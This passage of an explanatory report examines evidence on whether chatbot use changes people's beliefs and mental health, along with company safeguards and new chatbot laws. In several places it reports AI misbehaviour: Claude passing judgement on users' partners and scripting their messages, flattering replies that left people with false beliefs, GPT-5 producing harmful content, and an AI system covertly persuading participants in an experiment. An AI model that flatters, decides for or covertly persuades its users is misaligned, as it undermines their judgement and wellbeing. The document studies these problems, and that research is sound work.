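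In conversations that put people's value judgements at risk, Claude typically judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic. In those that put people's actions at risk, it typically wrote a complete script, such as a series of messages to a love interest with instructions on when to send each one. The risk in these conversations usually stayed at about the same level, as people came back with one decision after another. In all three groups, people generally asked for what they got and rarely objected.

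About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which they expected to make distortion more likely without being harmful by themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which people treat the chatbot as a master or a god, in 1 in 3,900. Conversations that scored higher on these factors generally had more disempowerment potential.

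Part of this correlation comes from how the two ratings are defined. A user who writes "tell me what to do" before every decision shows dependence and hands over actions in the same sentence, so the two ratings would rise together even if neither caused the other. The software also mistakenly flagged many conversations for authority projection when users had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

### People who seemed to have acted

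A small number of conversations suggested that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the software found signs that people had adopted a false belief. Some told Claude "you've opened my eyes", and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, or about 270, it found signs that people had done something they regretted. Many of these people had sent a message that Claude had written or helped them write, then felt it did not sound like them.

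Such remarks are the closest thing in the records to evidence that people changed their minds. Most people never tell a chatbot what happened next, so the true numbers could be much higher. However, the researchers had only a handful of real examples to test this part of the software on. A person who thanks Claude for opening their eyes may also have been fairly sure of the belief before the conversation.

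### Approval before and after acting

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that had received one or the other. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot. Users may also rate a conversation before they see its consequences, such as a brother's reply to a sharply worded message.

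Approval fell below average when people appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or done something that did not reflect their values. This result is partly a product of the method, because the software recognised such cases largely by expressions of regret, and someone who tells Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The software would mostly have missed people who sent a message Claude wrote and were pleased with the outcome. The result for value judgements is especially doubtful, because the researchers found no clear example of someone acting on a distorted one when testing the software.

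People who had adopted a false belief and acted on it gave more thumbs up than average. Someone who thinks Claude has helped them expose a plot has no reason to complain, so users' ratings are a poor way for a company to find out that its chatbot is spreading false beliefs.

Companies train chatbots on more than raw clicks, so the researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. Training a chatbot with such a model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not solve it either.

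### An increase during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest increase. But a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the share kept rising for several months. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The share may have risen because users became more willing to discuss painful subjects, or because more vulnerable people started leaving feedback.

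The rise could even come from better models. Suppose that 60 of every 100 rated conversations are complaints about plain errors and four have disempowerment potential. If improvements cut the complaints to 20 and nothing else changes, those four conversations are among 60 instead of 100, so their share rises from 4% to 6.7%.

### Outside researchers and Claude's records

Anthropic has also let outside researchers study Claude conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) published early results from groups at Stanford and Oxford, which each examined about 250,000 conversations from that spring. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only totals and summaries.

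The Stanford results, reported by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, are the most relevant to personal decisions. They found that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude did most of the work on its own in fewer than 5% of conversations about personal medical matters, compared with 59% of those about making slides. People used Claude's output unchanged 21% of the time for trivial tasks, but only 13% of the time for the most serious ones.

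These figures measure who directs a conversation, not whose opinion prevails, so they do not contradict the worry that people surrender their judgement to chatbots. A man who asks six times whether his wife is manipulating him is directing the conversation, but he may still leave it with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which users actively seek the verdicts that may mislead them.

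Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, in about half of all conversations. When users responded by challenging Claude's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning 82% of the time. This is encouraging, but Claude judged these outcomes too, and the figure doesn't cover conversations in which Claude was wrong and nobody noticed.

The Oxford group studied how people seem to feel while using Claude. In its early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, pushed back where Claude refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged where Claude was eccentric. Claude may have been responding to their mood as much as influencing it. As of August, the group had not published its full results.

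Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that the software's summaries sometimes "assume the worst". If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Sharma and colleagues used an earlier version of the same software. They summarised only conversations already rated moderate or severe, which reduces this risk, but they too noticed that some summaries did not describe the conversations faithfully.

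### Three years of ChatGPT histories

Researchers need the same person's conversations over a long period to see how that person's use changes. Under European data protection law, people can request a copy of their chat history and give it to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected histories this way from 300 paid volunteers in the United States and four European countries. Each volunteer had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. They averaged 461 conversations over nearly two years, and the collection runs from December 2022 to January 2026.

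Participants came to use ChatGPT for a wider range of subjects. An index of topic diversity, which rises when someone discusses more topics and divides their conversations more evenly among them, went from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If this is the standard version of the index, that is like going from three equally common topics to five or six. Conversations on GPT-4o were 33% more likely to be about health than those on the older GPT-3.5, 19% more likely to be about mental health, and half as likely to be about programming.

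The tone of the conversations changed too. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's messages that used human-like language, such as "I" or "I am glad", rose from about 30% to about 60%. Users' own human-like language, such as saying "please", stayed between 20% and 30%.

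People followed up on a suggestion from ChatGPT in about 11% of longer conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% afterwards. Karnam and colleagues call this steering and worry that it could influence people's beliefs and decisions. But the term covers any follow-up question or request for information that the user goes along with, including an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list.

Heavier use could have produced some of these trends by itself. Someone who opens ChatGPT three times in a month can cover at most three topics and has far fewer chances to treat it as a companion than someone who opens it 40 times. A fairer measure is the share of each participant's messages that treated ChatGPT as a companion, which rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%. People who started using ChatGPT later may also have differed from those who started early. GPT-4o did the labelling, and it was right only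 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the label.

By contrast, *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations with it* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report that people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10% fewer personal conversations. Carrigan had argued that asking a chatbot to do tasks tends to lead to confiding in it, and accepts that this small effect challenges the argument. However, people who keep using Claude for six months may be the ones who need it for work. Together, the two results give no reason to think that every chatbot gradually leads its users to confide in it.

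The ChatGPT histories also don't measure belief. Someone who asked only about code in 2023 and then about anxiety, diet and politics in 2025 has changed what they use ChatGPT for, but their beliefs may be the same.

### Vocabulary and opinion across populations

If chatbots influence how millions of people think, this may show in how they speak. ChatGPT overuses words such as "meticulous" and "intricacies". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study in which such words became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release, in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. The study attributed the increase to ChatGPT using a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT by combining data series that had previously followed a similar path.

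*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a weaker effect in unscripted speech. Some of the words that chatbots favour had become more common, but "delve", the most famous of them, had not risen significantly. The analysis did not estimate what would have happened without chatbots, and some of the words may already have been gaining popularity. Podcasters and academics often prepare what they say, possibly with a chatbot's help, which might explain why the other study found a clearer change.

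Writing is even harder to interpret. By one estimate, people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added in 2024 to PubMed, a database of medical research. A scientist who has ChatGPT polish an abstract may publish the word "intricacies" only because ChatGPT inserted it. Even people who do start using a chatbot's words don't necessarily adopt its opinions.

The same difficulty affects research on whether chatbots make people more alike. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which AI assistance made people's ideas or writing more similar. But people who submit similar essays about immigration could still disagree about it as much as before. To find out whether opinions have become more similar, researchers would have to ask people what they think when a chatbot is not helping them.

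Surveying the same people year after year could link chatbot use more directly to changes in their political or religious views. Like the surveys on loneliness, though, such surveys could not rule out other causes, such as leaving home. Mitchell and colleagues cite field studies of changes in users' ideological views, but these studies have the same weakness.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

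A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes closer to a direct test. An AI system covertly argued one side of the debate over universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Participants gave their opinion of the policy in weekly surveys. At the end, they answered three questions about it before and after a chat within the survey. One was whether the government should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month.

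The eight weeks of persuasion had little effect, which is surprising because a nine-minute conversation in the British experiments moved opinions by more than nine points out of 100. Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue and had nothing else to do, whereas everyday users open a chatbot for their own reasons and may pay little attention to an argument they did not ask for. Answering the same question every week could also have made participants in the eight-week study stick to their earlier answers.

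The result is evidence that companies could not easily shift their users' politics by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. It is weaker evidence about whether chatbots change worldviews in general, because the experiment tested persuasion on a single policy, whereas a person who talks to a chatbot about their marriage every night is asking for its opinion on something they care about deeply.

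### Whether heavy use changes worldviews

This evidence does not show whether heavy use changes people's worldviews, and most of these studies did not measure beliefs. Some people have clearly adopted false beliefs during long conversations, and the starkest examples are in the chat logs of people with delusions. For the much larger number of heavy users who stay well, the records show what they ask, how they ask it and how the chatbot replies, but not whether chatbot use changed their beliefs or values.

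A decisive study would randomly assign people to use chatbots more or less in their ordinary lives for at least a year. For example, researchers could give half of a group of light users a free subscription, and pay half of a group of heavy users to accept a daily limit. Everyone would choose what to talk about. The first comparison would test whether using a chatbot more changes people, and the second whether cutting back reverses any change.

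The researchers would need to measure basic values, political and religious views, trust in other people and participants' opinions of themselves before, during and well after the year. Questions with known answers would help show whether people's beliefs had become more or less accurate. Researchers should also compare how widely opinions vary within each group, because chatbots could make people's opinions more alike without changing the average. They should name a few main outcomes in advance, because if they tested 20 unrelated measures at the usual significance threshold, they could expect about one false positive even if chatbots had no effect.

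Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that heavy use shifts a value by 0.10 SD, but that the free subscription turns only 40 in every 100 people into heavy users. The difference between the groups as assigned would then be 0.04 SD. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here *r* is the correlation between people's answers at the start and at the end. The researchers would need about 9,800 people per group if they ignored the starting answers, but only about 3,500 if they used them and *r* was 0.8. If three in ten people dropped out, they would need to recruit about 5,000 per group to end up with 3,500.

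Even this trial could miss an effect on society. If chatbot users pass on new opinions to their friends, people in the comparison group will change too, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole schools or towns instead of individuals, but they would need many schools or towns.

No study of this kind appears to be complete. The longest controlled trial among Mitchell and colleagues' examples lasted 12 weeks and measured intimacy and self-disclosure rather than values. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers draws a new random sample for every study, so those researchers cannot yet follow the same users over time.

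## Safeguards and laws, and whether they work

Companies and lawmakers have acted without waiting for a year-long trial of heavy users, which would take several years to plan, run and publish. Since 2025, chatbot makers have retrained their models and added alerts, age checks and parental controls, and legislatures have begun to require some of these measures. The published tests mostly check how a chatbot replies to someone in distress. No company appears to have published a measurement of whether these changes have made users better off.

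### Retrained replies

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The updated model acknowledges the fear, tells the user that no aircraft can do this, suggests a way to calm down, and asks whether they could talk to a doctor, friend or relative.

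OpenAI measured the change in three ways. The first two columns of figures compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, and the last compares it with GPT-4o.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Desired replies in an automated test | Fall in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
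| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

The 91% comes from a test that OpenAI built from more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI warns in its technical document that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use, so the figure does not mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply.

The 65% fall is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not say how common undesired replies had been. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a week had one such conversation, a rate of 3.5% would mean 42,000 people a week received an undesired reply, while a rate of 0.35% would mean 4,200.

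OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it, so a high score shows that the model learned the guides, but not that following them helps people. A reply that recommends a crisis line can count as desired even if the user never calls. Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot gave her a crisis line number and advised her to seek help.

OpenAI could learn more by releasing an update to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else, then comparing how often each group showed signs of crisis. This comparison would still measure only what people typed. A company would need users' consent to ask how they were doing or to link their accounts to health records.

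Outside tests are less favourable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. The newest, GPT-5-mini, was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis but gave less safe advice. It is a smaller version of GPT-5, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT's default model.

In *OpenAI Discloses Troubling Data on ChatGPT Users' Mental Health*, Greenberg mentions a study in which GPT-5 produced harmful content 53% of the time, though it is unclear whether the researchers tested it before or after the update. GPT-5 also prolonged risky conversations in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Longer conversations aren't necessarily worse, since a crisis counsellor would also keep a suicidal person talking. But Greenberg objects that in one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer AI to people, and the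 chatbot invites them to stay by ending its reply with a question.

### Long conversations

Long conversations are a harder test, because danger may become clear only over many messages. In the DelusionEval tests, newer models more often failed to discourage self-harm when researchers added hundreds of earlier messages. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

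In May 2026, OpenAI announced that further changes had improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm. If this means the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most 67% beforehand, well below the earlier 95%. OpenAI probably used a harder test, and such percentages depend heavily on the conversations a company chooses.

The same update addressed warning signs spread across separate conversations. When someone raises a serious safety concern, a model now writes short notes, called safety summaries, that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. For example, if someone writes on Monday that they want to die and asks on Wednesday about the dose of a medicine, ChatGPT can use Monday's summary to recognize that the question may be a warning sign. In tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries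 averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes that could affect later replies.

ChatGPT also switches models during a conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes software that sends messages showing acute distress to a model better suited to handling them. The software can override the user's choice of model, which angered some people who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner.

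### Alerts, breaks and age checks

Some safeguards try to involve another person. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name one trusted contact, who must accept the role within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. According to OpenAI, the alert gives only the general reason for concern and doesn't include any of the user's chat.

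This could have helped someone like Rottenberg, whose parents and therapist did not know she was suicidal, but only if she had signed up. People who want to hide their distress have a reason not to sign up, and the most isolated people may have nobody to name. Parents can receive similar alerts about a linked teenager's account, but outside testers reported that none arrived.

OpenAI also estimates users' ages from their behaviour and restricts what users can see if it believes they are under 18. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a related setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about topics such as romantic role-play. The setting does not give parents access to conversations.

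*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, describes other companies' safeguards. Google programmed its chatbot not to act as a companion to minors or claim to have personal needs. Meta announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters. Character.AI went furthest and stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025. Common Sense Media still rates the chatbots of all the companies reviewed as a high or unacceptable risk. JCOTS adds that parental controls require parents to manage different settings on many products, and that companies disclose little about how well their safeguards work.

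ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI's figures for teenagers don't show whether the suggestions help.

### What the withdrawal of GPT-4o revealed

OpenAI has also removed a model that some users were attached to. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

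OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model earlier because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It said newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be 800,000 people if OpenAI was counting all 800 million weekly users, and fewer if it was counting only daily users. The percentage also doesn't measure how many people without a subscription would have chosen GPT-4o.

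*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. One woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. HMP Global Events' *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o* summarises a *Guardian* report in which people who were lonely or had mental health problems said the chatbot had made them feel seen. Its removal was sudden and left them without closure.

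Grief was one of several reasons for the protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also resented losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have strongly influenced these percentages. People may also exaggerate their feelings in public posts.

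Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. These posts also combined accounts of a valued relationship with complaints about how OpenAI had managed the change. Wu's collection covers a longer period and more languages, but it still includes only people who posted under the hashtag.

These posts are good evidence that people can become strongly attached to a general-purpose chatbot, even though OpenAI did not sell it as a companion. They are weaker evidence of emotional dependence. Distress at losing access to the chatbot is one sign of dependence, but people also grieve when they lose something that was good for them. Many users complained that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* found no significant difference in empathy scores. Users may instead have been reacting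 to the newer models' more cautious handling of distress.

No study appears to have measured the mood or loneliness of GPT-4o's users before and after OpenAI withdrew the model. Because the withdrawal date was announced, researchers could have compared regular users with similar subscribers who preferred other models. A lasting rise in loneliness among GPT-4o's users would suggest that they had lost real support. If they had instead started to see more of their friends, the chatbot had probably been taking the place of company.

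*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users made their own replacements for GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the model available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Withdrawing it from ChatGPT may therefore have moved some of the most attached users to versions without ChatGPT's alerts or model switching.

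### Laws in the United States

US state legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. New York passed the first such law in 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, also from 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It also bans sexually explicit material for users known to be minors and requires that they be reminded every three hours to take a break.

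Legislators in Colorado, Georgia, Washington and several other states have modelled proposals on the California law. Most would also forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and require them to disclose regularly that they are not human. But the proposals exempt many products and use vague terms such as "reasonable efforts". State attorneys general are usually responsible for enforcement, and they have few staff and many other consumer complaints to pursue.

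Earlier experiments suggest that some of these rules will do little. Neither an AI label nor a warning about flattery made flattering replies less influential. A break reminder after three hours would reach fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's teenage users, since the rest never use it that long without stopping. Those few may be the teenagers who most need a reminder, but many others could use a chatbot heavily in shorter sessions.

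Newer laws regulate the chatbot's design. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law requiring developers to publish a yearly assessment of the risks to children and submit to independent audits. New York followed on 28 October. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that its law prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. The chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy. It also may not pretend to be a friend, according to Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*.

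The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Violations can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and the state will set up a website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). A court could also order a company to shut down the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined. If a chatbot praises a teenager's poem, one reader might call the praise encouragement and another might call it flattery. Researchers who measure sycophancy face the same difficulty.

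Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, offer crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. The GUARD Act, a stricter proposal, would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification. The SAFE BOTs Act would block states from passing laws on the matters it covers and order a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health.

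Federal regulators have mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies including OpenAI, Google's parent company and Character.AI to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. States have also sued under older laws. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI's maker over a chatbot that called itself a doctor of psychiatry, and eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws.

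### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no section on mental health, but some of its general rules apply. It bans systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative techniques, or by exploiting their age or disability, if this is likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The ban on manipulation may be hard to apply to a chatbot that became flattering because users rated agreeable replies highly, since nobody intended to manipulate them.

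In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to order the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. The regulator later fined Replika's maker €5 million.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, intervention when users showed signs of emotional dependence, and a human to take over if someone mentioned suicide. To comply, companies would have to monitor intimate conversations closely.

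### Advice from health bodies and researchers

A workshop of more than 30 experts, supported by the World Health Organization (WHO), recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including the use of tools not intended for mental health (WHO, *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being*, 2026). The experts also wanted companies and governments to monitor long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and to involve clinicians and people with experience of mental illness in designing tools for mental health support. These recommendations are not formal WHO guidelines. In May 2026, four organisations made a similar call in the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI*.

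The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) says a chatbot may be a useful addition to treatment but not a replacement for a qualified professional. It recommends that clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use. The staff who first treated the Danish man with delusions did not do this in any detail. The advisory also recommends that developers encourage breaks, make chatbots seem less human and limit their memory, so that users do not feel they are in a continuous relationship.

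Some experimental evidence supports making chatbots seem less human, since warmer chatbots produced more attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The case for limiting memory is weaker. Two large trials found that memory had little effect on attachment. OpenAI's safety summaries also rely on a form of memory to recognise danger, and a chatbot without any memory would have no record that a user had been suicidal the day before.

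Researchers have also begun to organise. In February, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) announced that it was joining a new coalition founded by Zak Stein to study AI's psychological harms. The group, now called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, held its first conference in October at the University of North Carolina. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), participants agreed on seven research areas, including mental illness, relationships, dependence, and how people form beliefs, and planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep up to date.

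A speaker from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the situation a public health emergency. Trials of ordinary adults found effects too small to support that description of the average user. The claim would need evidence of severe harm to a small share of a very large number of users, or of harm to children, whom most of the trials did not include. The coalition describes its literature review as an effort to connect research with advocacy, so its claims are worth checking against the underlying studies.

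### Objections

The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private or safe outlet for some young people, such as those with an unsafe home or no adult they trust. A 15-year-old who is afraid to tell their parents that they are gay might lose that outlet under a ban, or if they thought an alert could reach their parents. Danish psychiatric records also include cases in which chatbots relieved patients' loneliness. A chatbot can help in these ways without claiming to have feelings or flattering anyone, so a rule against those behaviours would harm such a teenager less than a rule against access.

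Safeguards also reduce privacy. To detect a crisis, a company has to analyse people's private conversations, and its staff must review some of the alerts. People who know this may confide less or move to a service that doesn't check. Age checks can require an identity document or an estimate based on behaviour. If an age estimator wrongly treated, say, 2% of a billion adults as minors, 20 million people would have to prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot. JCOTS warns that laws requiring age checks may lead companies to collect more data about the minors they are meant to protect.

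In the United States, companies may also challenge chatbot laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, or whether users have a right to receive it. Rules on design, such as required break reminders, may be easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot can express. New York's ban on flattery regulates both design and expression.

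Lawmakers are acting before researchers have established which features cause harm. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence of a causal link between particular design features and harm across the population. It still recommends legislation because it sees risks in waiting too. In its view, governments waited too long to regulate social media, while companies held the relevant data and their voluntary measures failed.

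A rule requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users needs little further evidence, since almost nobody defends unsafe responses. Lawmakers have more reason to test rules that ban a warm manner or limit a chatbot's memory before making them permanent, because those rules might remove something helpful.

Requiring companies to report serious incidents would help fill the gap in the evidence. One Virginia bill, which legislators sent for further study, would have required companies to report, within 15 days, any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. Such reports would not prove that the chatbot was responsible, and companies would never hear about many cases. But regulators could compare reports from before and after a model changed, and investigate serious cases without waiting for a lawsuit.
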